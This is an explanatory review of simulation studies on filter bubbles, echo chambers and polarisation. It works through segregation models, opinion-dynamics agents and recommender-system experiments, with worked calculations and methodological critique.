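Chueca Del Cerro used a factorial design to study national identity in Catalonia, where a movement for independence from Spain has divided the public. The model has 2,500 agents, each with an identity between −1 (solely Spanish) and +1 (solely Catalan), where 0 means equally both. All agents have offline contacts, about 23 on average, and 2,000 also belong to an online network with about 45 contacts each. At each step, agents receive information from the media or their contacts, decide whether to pass it on, and may revise their identity.

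The design has three switches:

- **Network.** Online contacts are either random or homophilous. In the homophilous version, more than 90% of contacts lie within 0.5 of each other on the identity scale.
- **Filter.** With the filter off, an agent is equally likely to receive supportive and opposing information from the media. With it on, agents who are online first receive information within 0.5 of their own identity.
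- **Starting opinions.** Identities come either from an abstract bell curve centred on 0 or from a 2011 survey by the Catalan Centre for Opinion Studies, in which the average was 0.45.

Chueca Del Cerro ran each of the eight combinations 100 times, for 400 steps each time, and measured polarisation with the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same value.

| Online network | Filter | Gini, abstract start | Gini, survey start |
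|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Homophilous | Off | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Random | On | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Homophilous | On | 0.21 | 0.17 |

With the abstract start, homophily alone adds 0.03 and the filter alone adds 0.04, but together they add 0.13. The two causes reinforce each other here, whereas in the triple-filter model they overlapped. A likely reason is that agents behind a filter still hear opposing views from mixed contacts, and agents with like-minded contacts still hear them from unfiltered media. Turning on both switches mostly closes both routes.

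Averaged over the two orders, the filter contributes 0.07 and homophily 0.06 with the abstract start. With the survey start, the filter contributes 0.035 and homophily 0.045. Rounding in the published values could produce differences this large, so the two causes seem to matter about equally in this model. A substantial part of the effect, 0.06 of 0.13 with the abstract start and 0.03 of 0.08 with the survey start, appears only when both are present.

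The word "polarisation" could mislead here, however, because homophily and the filter together kept agents from converging but did not push the population as a whole further apart. A bell curve like the one in the abstract version has a Gini coefficient of about 0.22 when calculated the same way, so even the highest final value, 0.21, is no greater than the starting value. Chueca Del Cerro also observes that combining homophily with the filter preserved most of the initial variation. When the simulation started from survey data, some agents did cluster, with one group near "solely Catalan", another near the centre and fewer agents in between. The Gini coefficient cannot distinguish such clusters from an even spread.

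The coefficient is also an awkward measure for comparing the two starting populations. It requires positive values, so Chueca Del Cerro added 1 to every identity. As a result, the same spread of identities gives a coefficient 45% higher when the original average is 0 than when it is 0.45, and the survey population tends to drift towards 0.

Switching homophily on also has a weaker effect than the name suggests. In the abstract version, about 62% of random pairs already lie within 0.5 of each other, and the switch raises the share of similar contacts to more than 90%. In the random network, the filter makes little difference when agents accept only information within less than 0.4 of their own identity, because nearly everyone converges on the centre with or without it.

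Interactions between social and technological causes can reverse an effect. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes simulations of link recommenders that varied biased assimilation, the tendency to be influenced more by similar opinions. Without that tendency, some recommenders reduced polarisation and others slightly increased it. When the tendency was strong, polarisation rose less with any of the recommenders than with the bias alone, apparently because the recommenders introduced people to more varied contacts than they would have chosen themselves. If a recommender adds 0.1 to polarisation in one kind of population and removes 0.1 in another, its average contribution is zero, which is wrong for both populations, so a researcher has to report the result for every combination.

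### When users and algorithm adapt to each other

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed preferences and several kinds of recommender, with and without a feedback loop between users and recommender. Without the loop, the software learned from users' choices only once, whereas with it the software learned again after every round, partly from choices that its earlier recommendations had influenced.

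The study measured how much the items chosen by similar users overlapped, and compared this with the overlap under a perfect recommender that knew everyone's preferences. When the software learned only once, overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When it kept learning, overlap rose above that level under every recommender except the random one, and users got no more value from their choices. Since preferences could not change, the extra overlap must have come from the loop between recommendations and choices. The comparison is imperfect, because the version that learned once also began with 50 rounds of random recommendations instead of 10.

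Holding preferences fixed makes this experiment possible, but on a real platform tastes, friendships and the supply of content may all change along with the algorithm. Koley and Digrajkar found that a recommender that did not retrain became less accurate as the simulated network changed, with its score for predicting interactions falling from 0.85 to 0.71 by step 50 (0.5 would be guesswork). Content creators can adapt too. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) describes a model by Lin and co-workers in which creators and users adapted to each other through a recommender, and opinions converged towards a few distinct groups.

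A factorial design can measure how much mutual adaptation matters, but it can't divide that effect between users and the algorithm. Suppose that 50% of what users read agrees with them when neither their tastes nor the algorithm can change. The share is 55% if only tastes change, 60% if only the algorithm does, and 85% if both do. Of the 35-point increase, users produce 5 points alone and the algorithm produces 10 alone. The other 20 appear only when each responds to the other. The Shapley value would assign 10 of those points to each side, but this is a convention, and no further runs could show that it is more accurate than a split of 5 and 15.

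## Can bubbles form with no recommender at all?

Several models that contain no recommender still produce filter bubbles or echo chambers. In the triple-filter model, clusters appear even when everyone receives the same central news. In other models, simulated users narrow their own consumption, and agents run by language models form like-minded networks with no ranking algorithm. Measuring a recommender's effect therefore requires knowing how much narrowing would happen without it, which depends on how people respond to disagreement. Some leave, and the classic model of leaving comes from the study of housing.

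### Schelling's model of segregation

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, began with 70 people in a line, 35 of each of two kinds, in random order. Each person wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to be of their own kind, and anyone who lacked this moved to the nearest point that offered it. At the start 26 people were dissatisfied, and their moves made others who had been content move too. After two rounds everybody was satisfied, but the line had sorted into six blocks. On average 81.5% of a person's neighbours were now of the same kind, and 30 of the 70 people had no neighbour of the other kind, though nobody had required more than half of their neighbours to be like them. A line in which the two kinds alternated would also have satisfied everyone.

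Schelling then scattered 138 counters of two kinds over a board of 208 squares, counting those on the eight surrounding squares as a counter's neighbours. When the rule for both kinds was that at least half of a counter's neighbours should be like it, like neighbours ended up outnumbering unlike ones by four to one or more, which Schelling called "striking" segregation. When the rule required only about a third, the ratio stayed below 1.5 to one, and he called the segregation "slight".

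Mathematicians have since found the exact threshold for simpler versions of the model. *Tipping Points in Schelling Segregation* (2013) puts it at about 0.353 for two equally large groups on a ring. According to *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (2015), when the share of similar neighbours that agents demand is between 0.353 and 0.5, the length of uniform stretches on the ring grows exponentially with neighbourhood size.

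The feedback is strong enough to override what people want. Pancs and Vriend (2003) gave every agent a strict preference for perfect integration, and their simulated city still became segregated. Schelling's general lesson was that "inferences about individual motives can usually not be drawn from aggregate patterns". A like-minded online forum is therefore poor evidence that its members practise strong selective exposure.

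### From neighbourhoods to online groups

Törnberg (2025), in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, replaced the squares of the board with online communities such as forums and group chats, and included no filtering algorithm. The paper lists 100 agents in 20 communities. Each agent holds one of two opinions and never changes it. At each step, a randomly chosen agent meets ten members of its community. If the share who agree with it is at or below a threshold θ (theta), the agent moves to another community chosen at random.

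Communities stay mixed when θ is very low. The outcome changes sharply around 0.1, and above that they sort into nearly uniform groups. At 0.2 this happens almost immediately. Törnberg contrasts the threshold of 0.1 with one of about 0.3 in Schelling's spatial model and concludes that online groups amplify segregation.

The jump at 0.1 comes from counting contacts. In a perfectly mixed community each contact is as likely to agree as to disagree, so ten contacts can turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. Nobody agrees in one of them, and exactly one contact agrees in ten of them. An agent that leaves only when nobody agrees therefore has a chance of 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, of leaving at each turn. An agent that also leaves when just one contact agrees has a chance of 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. In general, with *k* contacts,

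P(leave) = [C(k,0) + C(k,1) + … + C(k,m)] / 2^k

where C(k,i) is the number of ways in which exactly *i* of the *k* contacts can agree, and *m* is θ × *k* rounded down. With ten contacts, *m* is 0 for every θ below 0.1 and 1 for every θ from 0.1 up to 0.2. Agents with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.19 behave identically.

A constant 1.1% chance would not sort a population, but in the same calculation for communities that are no longer balanced, the chance rises steeply for agents in the minority.

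| Share of the community that agrees with the agent | Chance of leaving, if only when nobody agrees | Chance of leaving, if also when one contact agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01% | 0.17% |
| 50% | 0.10% | 1.07% |
| 40% | 0.60% | 4.6% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 15% |
| 20% | 11% | 38% |

Suppose a community of 100 starts with a split of 55 to 45, which is typical when opinions are assigned by coin flip. If each agent has one turn per round, then under the looser rule in the right-hand column about one minority member leaves per round and one majority member leaves every four rounds. Newcomers come equally from both camps on average, so the gap of ten members widens by about 8% per round. At that rate it doubles every nine rounds, and the growth speeds up as the minority shrinks. Under the stricter rule, the gap widens by less than 1% per round and reaches only about 16 members after 50 rounds.

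By this calculation, a mixed community is unstable under both rules, and the threshold at 0.1 separates fast sorting from slow sorting. The threshold's position depends on how long the simulation runs, and Törnberg notes that the model does not necessarily settle in that time.

The community of 100 in this example matches a later version of the model, published in May 2026. In *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, Törnberg (2026) simulates 2,000 agents in 20 communities for 50 rounds and finds the same threshold. Changing the number of agents between 1,000 and 8,000, or the number of communities between 10 and 80, makes little difference. The first version's figure of 100 agents is probably the average membership of one community. A total of 100 agents would leave only five members per community, too few for ten different contacts.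 If agents met the same members repeatedly, groups that small would also sort themselves below 0.1.

### Why so tolerant a population sorts itself

Comparing 0.1 with 0.3 makes the agents look more tolerant than they are. An agent with a threshold of 0.1 stays only if at least two of its ten contacts agree with it, so it demands 20% agreement. In Schelling's results, segregation was slight when agents demanded that one third of their neighbours be like them and rose rapidly between 35% and 50%, so the spatial threshold is a little higher than 0.3. A fairer comparison is 0.2 with about 0.35.

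Some of the remaining difference comes from how agents judge their surroundings. Schelling's article also contains a model of bounded groups, which he says applies to clubs, churches and universities. Members of these groups know the composition of the whole group. Schelling reasoned that if both kinds of member accept being a minority of 25% but no smaller, any mixture between 25% and 75% will survive. By the same reasoning, a community split 55 to 45 should last indefinitely if its members require only 20% of the community to be their own kind.

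Törnberg's agents leave such a community because they judge it by a new sample of only ten members each turn. Over 50 turns in a perfectly mixed community, about 42% of them would draw at least one sample bad enough to make them leave. If they saw 20 members instead of ten, with the same threshold of 0.1, their chance of leaving each turn would fall from 1.1% to 0.02%. The fast cascade therefore requires people who quit after one unlucky visit. Someone who judged a forum by a month of reading would act more like an agent with a large sample and would rarely leave a balanced group.

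The model is still relevant, since some people do leave forums after a single hostile thread. But sample size matters as much as group structure, and Törnberg varied the sample size only in the formula. The simulations that tested robustness varied the numbers of agents and communities instead.

### The preference in the model

The bubbles in the 2025 paper's model need a homophily preference, although the paper's title denies this. According to the text, "only a weak homophily preference governs their decision to move". An agent with a threshold leaves when too few people share its opinion. If agents ignored opinions, no exit would depend on them and no feedback could start.

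The 2026 title rules out only a preference for homogeneity, which is more accurate. An agent in this model is as satisfied in a community where 60% agree with it as in one where everyone does. It avoids isolation but doesn't seek out like-minded groups. Törnberg also writes in 2025 that sorting happens even when individuals prefer integrated states. The simulation doesn't support this claim because its agents have no such preference, though Pancs and Vriend showed something similar for neighbourhoods.

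When a model divides the blame for filter bubbles between people and algorithms, a run without the recommender still contains a social cause if agents keep a weak dislike of isolation. That dislike and the ease of moving cause the bubble that remains.

### Adding an algorithm to the groups

Törnberg suggested in a 2025 paper that filtering algorithms could preserve mixed groups, because users who see more agreement have less reason to leave, but did not simulate the idea. The 2026 version tests it with an algorithm that picks a fraction *b* of each agent's ten contacts from group members who share the agent's opinion, while the rest remain random. With θ at 0.1 and 30 runs for each setting, stronger filtering led to much less sorting. Agents also saw less agreement among their contacts, even though the algorithm was selecting contacts who agreed with them.

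Much of this result follows from the rule for leaving. If *b* is 0.1, one contact is certain to agree, and the agent leaves a mixed community only if the other nine all disagree, a chance of 1 in 512. If *b* is 0.2, two contacts are certain to agree and the agent never leaves. The communities then stay mixed, and about 60% of an agent's contacts agree with it, because the filter selects two who agree and half of the other eight agree by chance. Without the filter, agents sort themselves into like-minded communities and the figure approaches 100%. A filter stronger than necessary brings back some of the narrowing. At a *b* of 0.8, agents would remain in mixed communities, but 90% of their contacts would agree with them.

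In the counterfactual run without the filter, agreement rises to about 100%, so the filter prevented about 40 points of narrowing. Someone who only compared the platform before and after the filter came in would see agreement rise from 50% to 60% and wrongly blame the filter for ten points of narrowing.

Törnberg cites a similar finding by Pansanella and co-workers in a model where agents rewire a network. The 2026 paper also warns that pushing users towards opposing views could speed up sorting. That is a reasonable inference from the mechanism, but the simulation did not test it, because it only added agreeable contacts.

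The strength of this argument depends on whether disagreement makes real users leave. Törnberg examined comments from 2008 to 2015 in r/MensRights, a Reddit forum that other researchers often describe as an echo chamber. For each month, Törnberg measured how far each user's language was from the forum's average, and counted users as having left after six months without a post. Among the quarter of users closest to the average, 13.5% left, compared with 20.0% of the quarter furthest from it.

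This gradient is much gentler than the model's, where agents in a 40% minority leave about 28 times as often as those in the 60% majority under the looser rule. Language is a rough measure of opinion, so the real effect may be stronger, but language also reflects differences in topic and style. Törnberg presents the analysis as an illustration. It follows a single forum, so it can't show whether the people who left regrouped elsewhere, which is half of the mechanism.

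### Why follower networks may behave differently

Törnberg does not expect the same cascade on platforms where users follow individuals, such as X or Bluesky. Someone who moves from one forum to another changes the composition of both for everyone else there. Unfollowing someone changes only the user's own feed, or both people's feeds if the tie is mutual, so nobody else becomes more likely to leave. A cascade would require users to abandon whole regions of the network together, in a network where most people's contacts also know each other. Törnberg concludes that follower networks are unlikely to become more homogeneous than their users want.

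Neither version simulates a follower network, so the argument rests on reasoning rather than simulation results. Its weak point is reposting. If Ana unfollows Ben, she stops reposting his posts to her followers, so their feeds change too. Whether that is enough to start a cascade depends on how much of a feed consists of reposts.

Information can also cascade through a network whose ties never change. *Cascades across networks are sufficient for the formation of echo chambers* (2021) reports a model in which rapid sharing creates echo chambers if users find their sources credible. Earlier explanations relied on users dropping or replacing their contacts. So even if Törnberg is right that unfollowing does not cascade, echo chambers may still form in a follower network without a recommender.

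### Rational agents who stop listening

In Törnberg's model, people change places but keep their opinions. Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018), in *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, let opinions change and asked whether echo chambers can form without errors of reasoning. Their agents try to estimate a quantity whose true value is 0.5. Each agent starts with five noisy readings. The average of these readings is its initial estimate, and their spread determines its uncertainty. Agents then tell each other their estimates honestly, trust what they hear, forget nothing and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

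An agent listens only to agents whose estimates lie within β times its uncertainty of its own estimate. Suppose β is 2 and an agent has an estimate of 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.15. It listens to agents with estimates between 0.4 and 1.0, a range that includes the truth. After hearing from several agents with estimates near 0.7, its uncertainty might fall to 0.05. It then listens only to agents with estimates between 0.6 and 0.8, so it ignores those who have the right answer.

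Madsen and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of settings, with 1,000 agents in the random networks. Most beliefs moved towards the truth, but some agents became permanently certain of a wrong answer and stayed in contact with others who shared it. This happened to more agents in larger networks. An agent with an unusual estimate finds few allies in a small network, and its confidence grows slowly, but it almost always finds some allies when it can reach everyone.

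The chambers were also hard to break up. In one test, 20% of the agents were "Socratic", meaning they sought out people whose views were far from their own. This reduced the similarity between connected agents by only about 2%, and not at all when β was 0.1. Broadcasting the true value to everybody at regular intervals helped more, especially early in a run, before agents had become confident, but some agents still kept their mistaken beliefs.

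Madsen and colleagues conclude that networks alone are sufficient to promote echo chambers. That claim is too strong, because the rule for whom to listen to already filters for like-minded people. It is a form of bounded confidence with a threshold that shrinks as the agent grows surer. An agent that trusts others completely has no rational reason to ignore an honest estimate just because it differs, and Madsen and colleagues justify the rule partly by citing evidence that people favour agreeable sources. The agents make no errors with the estimates they accept, except that they treat each one as fresh evidence although they all derive from the same initial readings. This makes them more certain than the evidence warrants.

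The effect of network size holds despite this criticism, and it makes a baseline without technology harder to define. A platform with no recommender can still let someone use a search box or a public list of groups to find the few dozen people in the world who share an odd belief. If the run without a recommender also removes that reach, the modeler will attribute to the recommender narrowing that the rest of the platform would have caused.

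### Confirmation bias without any contact

The simulation in *The roots of polarization in the individual reward system*, where confirmation bias alone drives attitudes apart, has 10,000 isolated agents who spend 90 days rating two things of equal value, such as two policies. Each day an agent states which it prefers and then receives one item of news about each. The news is good (+1) or bad (−1) with equal probability. The agent adjusts each rating by the rule

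new rating = old rating + learning rate × (news − old rating)

The learning rate is higher for news that confirms the agent's stated preference, meaning good news about the favourite or bad news about the alternative. In the moderate-bias version, the rate is 0.3 for confirming news and 0.1 for other news.

Those two numbers determine where the ratings settle. When the favourite stands at 0.5, good news raises it by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and bad news lowers it by 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, so the two cancel. The other policy settles around −0.5 in the same way. In general, the favourite settles around the difference between the two learning rates, divided by their sum. That gives 0.25 for the low bias in the study (0.25 and 0.15) and 0.75 for the high bias (0.35 and 0.05). The population did not divide clearly under low bias, but it split into two camps as the bias grew. Chance or a slight initial preference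 decided which camp an agent joined.

These agents saw balanced news throughout, so an audit of their exposure would find no filter bubble. The narrowing happens in how much weight they give the news. Polarised attitudes on a real platform are therefore weak evidence that its algorithm showed people one-sided material, and a study that measures attitudes needs a baseline level of polarisation above zero even when exposure is balanced.

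How far above zero is less certain. The moderate learning rates come from laboratory experiments in which people chose between options for rewards, and political opinions may not respond to news in the same way. The agents also never hear from each other, so a moderate friend cannot pull them back. In the laboratory, the bias disappeared when people copied someone else's choice instead of making their own. If the same is true of opinions, a platform that constantly invites users to state their views could strengthen the bias without any algorithm, so a counterfactual run that removes the recommender should still include those invitations.

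The researchers also tested what happens when the evidence changes. They continued the simulation for 90 days after day 90, and in that period news about one of the two policies could no longer be bad. With moderate bias alone, nearly everyone came to favour that policy, and no extreme supporters of the other remained. When each agent's news also matched its past statements, as a personalising algorithm might arrange, a large group of extreme supporters remained. By day 90, the algorithm had made existing camps more extreme, but its effect on whether people could change their minds appeared only after the evidence changed. That effect also depends on the users, because with high bias some extreme supporters remained even without the algorithm.

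## Do content recommenders narrow or widen what people consume?

If people narrow their consumption on their own, a content recommender might speed up the narrowing or slow it down. Early evidence from the film recommendation website MovieLens suggests that recommenders slow the narrowing. Several teams have since built simulations to explain or test that finding, and their results disagree.

### What happened on MovieLens

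Nguyen (2014) describes, on the website of the research group that runs MovieLens, a study in which the group followed users over time. The researchers used the tags that users had given films to measure how varied a set of films was. They left out each person's first 15 ratings, because the site had presented those films to learn the person's taste, and ratings from the next three months, when people may rate films they saw before joining. They split the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and compared the beginning of each history with its end. One group of users had followed recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and the other had never followed any.

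*Exploring the filter bubble* (2014) found that films became more alike over time both for users who followed recommendations and for those who did not, but less so for the followers. The recommendations themselves also narrowed slightly, and followers gave their films higher ratings. Nguyen concludes that narrowing is a natural part of developing preferences and that a recommender can counteract it.

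The data fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because users chose for themselves whether to take suggestions. Those who did may have been more curious to begin with, and might have narrowed less on any website. Both groups also used MovieLens, so the data don't show what people would have watched if the site had offered no recommendations.

### A model of users who learn from what they try

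Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, built a model to explain the MovieLens result. Users in the model don't know how much they will enjoy an item until they try it, and trying it also teaches them something about similar items. Someone who has seen the action film *John Wick* can better guess whether they would like its sequel than whether they would like an unrelated film.

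The items form a ring, and neighbouring items are similar. The number ρ (rho) sets the correlation between the values of neighbours, and the correlation between items *d* steps apart is ρ^d. If ρ is 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 for neighbours and 0.25 for items two steps apart. At each turn, a user picks the untried item with the highest score:

score = expected value − ½ × γ × variance

The variance measures how unsure the user is about the item, and γ (gamma) is the user's risk aversion. A user with γ = 0 cares only about the expected value, while a user with a high γ avoids items they are unsure about.

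The researchers illustrate this with four items on a ring, where items 1 and 3 are next to item 0 and item 2 is opposite it. The user initially expects each item to have a value of 0, with a variance of 1. The user then tries item 0 and finds it mildly disappointing, with a value of −0.5. With ρ at 0.5, the user's beliefs about the other items change as follows.

| | Items 1 and 3 (neighbours) | Item 2 (opposite) |
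|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 | 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.125 |
| Variance | 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 | 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375 |
| Score if γ = 1 | −0.625 | −0.594 |
| Score if γ = 2 | −1.000 | −1.063 |

After a disappointing first item, its neighbours look worse than the opposite item but more predictable. The two options score equally when the user's risk aversion, γ, is 4/3. A user with a lower γ tries the opposite item next, and a user with a higher γ stays close to the first item. If the first experience had been +0.5, the neighbours would have had a higher expected value and a lower variance than the opposite item, so every user would have stayed close to the first item.

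The same algebra gives the threshold for any disappointment of size *y* and any correlation, as long as the starting variance is 1:

γ = 2y / [ρ(1 + ρ)]

If the disappointment is twice as bad, the threshold doubles to 8/3, so fewer users stay. Raising ρ to 0.9 lowers the threshold to about 0.58, so more users stay. This is because when items are very similar, one experience with an item makes its neighbours so predictable that even a mildly cautious user prefers them.

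In the full simulations, each user consumes 20 of 200 items. An item's value to a user has a personal part and a part that everyone shares. Aridor and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, users rely on their own beliefs and experience. In the second, a recommender has access to the shared part of every item's value and combines it with the user's existing beliefs. In the third, users have perfect information about what they would enjoy. The researchers ran 100 populations of 100 users for each combination of risk aversion, uncertainty, ρ and the weight of the shared part.

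Narrowing was measured by how close together a user's consecutive choices were on the ring. When ρ was zero, trying one item taught users nothing about the others, so nothing narrowed and the results were the same with no recommendations, with recommendations, and with perfect information. When ρ was above zero, users without recommendations chose items closer and closer together. Recommendations reduced this narrowing, though not as much as perfect information did. The differences grew with ρ and with risk aversion.

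Recommendations also made users more alike. The researchers measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of items two people have both consumed divided by the number at least one of them has consumed. If two users consume 20 items each and share four, the index is 4/36, or 0.11. If they chose at random from 200 items, they would share two on average, for an index of about 0.05. Similarity was lowest without recommendations, when users settled in different parts of the ring, and highest with them, because everybody learned about the same widely liked items. Recommendations made users more alike than perfect information did, and so more alike than their tastes warranted.

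In this model, a narrow range is not always bad for the user. Without recommendations, users who were indifferent to risk enjoyed their choices less, on average, when those choices were more varied. A user who likes the first item keeps choosing similar ones, while a disappointed user tries something different, so variety can be a sign of bad luck. Recommendations helped users choose items they enjoyed more, but this benefit shrank as ρ rose, because users then learned more from their own experience.

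The model shows that cautious learning could produce the MovieLens pattern. Because the researchers designed the model with that pattern in mind, it isn't independent evidence that cautious learning was the actual cause. The recommender is also idealised, since it knows the shared value of every item from the start and knows what each user believes, so it never has to infer anything from clicks.

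### Diversity within and between users

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, argue that a recommender does not have to trade filter bubbles for homogenization. They place each item on a genre scale and use it to measure two kinds of diversity. Intra-user diversity is the variance of the genres that one person consumes, averaged over all users. Inter-user diversity is the variance of users' average genres. They define the filter bubble effect as inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity.

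An invented example with two readers, who read two articles each, shows how the quantities behave.

| | First reader | Second reader | Inter-user diversity | Intra-user diversity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | −3 and −1 | 1 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Recommender A | −2 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommender B | −3 and 1 | −1 and 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

Recommender A moves both readers towards the centre without widening what either of them reads. Recommender B gives each a wider range. When everyone consumes the same number of items, the diversity within readers and the diversity between readers add up to the variance of everything consumed, which is 5 without a recommender, 2 with A and 5 with B. Since that total can change, a recommender can raise both diversities, lower both, or raise one and lower the other.

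The ratio falls from 4 to 1 under Recommender A, even though each reader's range stays just as narrow. If a filter bubble means the narrowing of one person's information, intra-user diversity measures it, but the ratio partly measures something else.

The simulation has 1,000 users and 100 rounds. It starts with ten items, and five more arrive in each round. Every user has a fixed favourite genre and consumes one new item per round. The value of an item is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's favourite. Users see only rough estimates of quality and genre, and combine them with a signal from the recommender. The researchers tested seven versions, with 15 runs each:

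- Four were baselines, in which the system supplied nothing, the true genre, the true quality, or both.
- Three used past consumption. One reported how often people had consumed an item, one gave more weight to the choices of similar users, and one supplied both signals.

The three versions based on past consumption produced a much lower ratio than no recommender, almost entirely because they reduced inter-user diversity. Most users had tastes near the middle of the scale, so items from the middle collected the most views, which the recommender then passed on as a sign of quality. Users with unusual tastes moved towards the middle, but each user's range (intra-user diversity) stayed about as wide as before.

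Anwar and colleagues then designed two recommenders that widen what people consume. The first compares an item's popularity only with that of other items in its genre, so the favourites of every genre stand out. It raised intra-user diversity but lowered inter-user diversity. The second promotes good items from unusual genres and raised both kinds of diversity. Its users got about as much value from their choices as users with no recommender, while users of the first got about as much as users of recommenders based on past consumption.

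The 2024 paper's criticism of earlier work is only partly fair to Aridor and colleagues, who measured each user's range and the similarity between users separately and found a trade-off between them. The main disagreement is about results. A recommender widens each user's range in the 2019 model, while the usual kinds of recommender do not change it in the 2024 model. Perfect information also has opposite effects. It reduces narrowing in the 2019 model, but in the 2024 model it raises the ratio above its level with no recommender, because users who can identify good items close to their taste consume those.

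### A recommender that learns from its own effects

Chaney and colleagues found that when a recommender is repeatedly retrained on choices it has influenced, users become more alike without benefiting. The way their simulated users choose explains why.

A user multiplies the value they expect from each item by a weight for its position in the list and picks the item with the highest result. The weight for position *n* is n^(−0.8), which is 1 for the first place, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth. The user therefore picks the second item over the first only if they expect it to be worth more than 1.74 times as much.

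A hypothetical site has two films, A and B, and new users arrive every week. They watch the film listed first unless they like the other more than 1.74 times as much. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but only 20% like B enough to choose it when A is listed first. In the first week A happens to get a few more views, so a recommender based on popularity lists it first. In the second week 80% of users watch A, and 30% watch it although they would have enjoyed B more. The software retrains on these choices, treats them as strong evidence that people want A, and keeps A first, so the third week goes the same way. Users' preferences are still evenly split, but this can no longer be inferred from the viewing data.

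In the simulations, users who got less value from their choices tended to make choices that overlapped more with those of the person the software treated as most similar to them. The feedback loop therefore probably did more harm to users whom the software represented badly. Chaney and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to correct for the recommender's influence by reweighting the training data. Users then got more value and their choices overlapped less, which suggests that the loop is a fault in how the software learns and that designers could reduce it.

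The size and even the direction of the effect depend on which users the researchers compare. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person whose preferences the software estimated to be closest. *T-RECS* includes a replication with 400 runs per recommender, which gave broadly similar results. But *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021), by the same Princeton team, reports that an early version of the replication paired users by their true preferences instead. Because of that one-line difference in the code, two of the main recommenders made users less alike than ideal recommendations did.

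Both ways of pairing users are reasonable. A recommender gives similar lists to users with similar estimated preferences, so pairing by those estimates picks out the users it is most likely to have pushed together. Pairing by true preferences picks out users who ought to receive similar lists, and they will look diverse if the recommender's estimates fail to show that they are similar. The broader claim that recommenders make users more alike is safer, because Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random. In those pairs, every recommender except the random one still made users more alike than ideal recommendations did, and the popularity-based one did so most.

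### Informing users or selecting for them

The three models differ in how much users know before they choose, which determines what a recommender can do for them.

| Model | What users are unsure about | What the recommender does | Each user's range | Similarity between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues | How much they would enjoy untried items | Reveals the value that everyone shares | Wider | Higher |
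| Anwar and colleagues, past consumption | The quality and genre of items | Reports what others consumed | Hardly changed | Higher |
| Chaney and colleagues | Almost nothing | Orders the list | Not measured | Higher |

The users simulated by Chaney and colleagues know, on average, 98% of an item's value in advance. A recommender can therefore give them almost no new information, and can affect them only by putting some items ahead of others. In the 2019 model, users stay in a small area because they lack information, and they leave it when they get more. Users in the 2024 model know their own taste but misjudge the items, so they leave their favourite genre partly by mistake. Better information about genres brings them back to it and narrows their range.

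The models also contain different feedback loops. Users in the 2019 model learn from what they consume, while the recommender already has the information it needs. In the model by Chaney and colleagues, only the recommender learns. Neither model can show what happens when users are discovering their tastes while a recommender infers those tastes from the same choices.

In all three models, recommenders make users more alike, but researchers disagree on what to call this. Winecoff and colleagues call greater similarity between users a filter bubble effect, whereas Anwar and colleagues use a ratio that treats it as a weaker filter bubble. Two papers could therefore report the same simulated outcome as opposite findings.

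In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) ran a six-month field experiment with more than 1,000 MovieLens users to test whether recommendations inform people. For each user, they randomly divided the 750 films the site would most strongly recommend into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It only asked for the user's opinion of films from the second, which drew attention to them without recommending them. It did neither with the third.

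Users watched 1.2% of the films in the third group. Drawing attention to a film added 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it added 1.8. Recommending a film also made people more likely to look up its details and, if they had been unsure about it, moved their expectations closer to the site's predictions. So recommendations did more than draw attention to films. The experiment also found signs that watching a film taught users about similar films, the process that drives narrowing in the 2019 model. It found no such effect from recommendations alone.

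These results favour the assumption that recommenders inform users, at least for films on a non-commercial site that exists to give useful advice. They don't show whether recommendations widened the range of films anyone watched, because the main comparison was how many films people watched from each group. A social media feed may inform its users less, since they can judge a short post by reading it.

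Accurate recommenders may also be less informative. In simulations with film and book data, *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) found that recommenders that predict a user's next choice from their recent sequence of choices were generally more accurate and produced stronger filter bubbles. This may be because they give too much weight to recent behaviour. The 2019 model suggests that accurate recommendations can tell people little they don't already know. Someone who loved the first *John Wick* film will probably like the sequel, but could have worked that out without a recommender.

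### Fixed and changing tastes

Users' tastes stay fixed in all three models, so changing tastes can't explain why their results differ. Tastes do change in a fourth model, by Jiang and co-workers, which Winecoff and colleagues compare with two of the others. In that model, a user's liking for an item grows with every interaction. Interests narrow because of how users respond to what they consume, and the recommender affects how fast this happens. Consumption also changes the user in the triple-filter model.

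In a simple invented model, a listener begins with one point for jazz and one for folk, chooses each genre with probability proportional to its points, and adds a point to whichever they hear. After one jazz track, the chance of choosing jazz again is two thirds. After ten tracks chosen this way, the leading genre has on average 73% of the points. If a recommender instead always plays the leading genre, that genre ends up with 11 of the 12 points, or 92%. The listener's habits account for the rise from 50% to 73%, and the recommender accounts for the rest.

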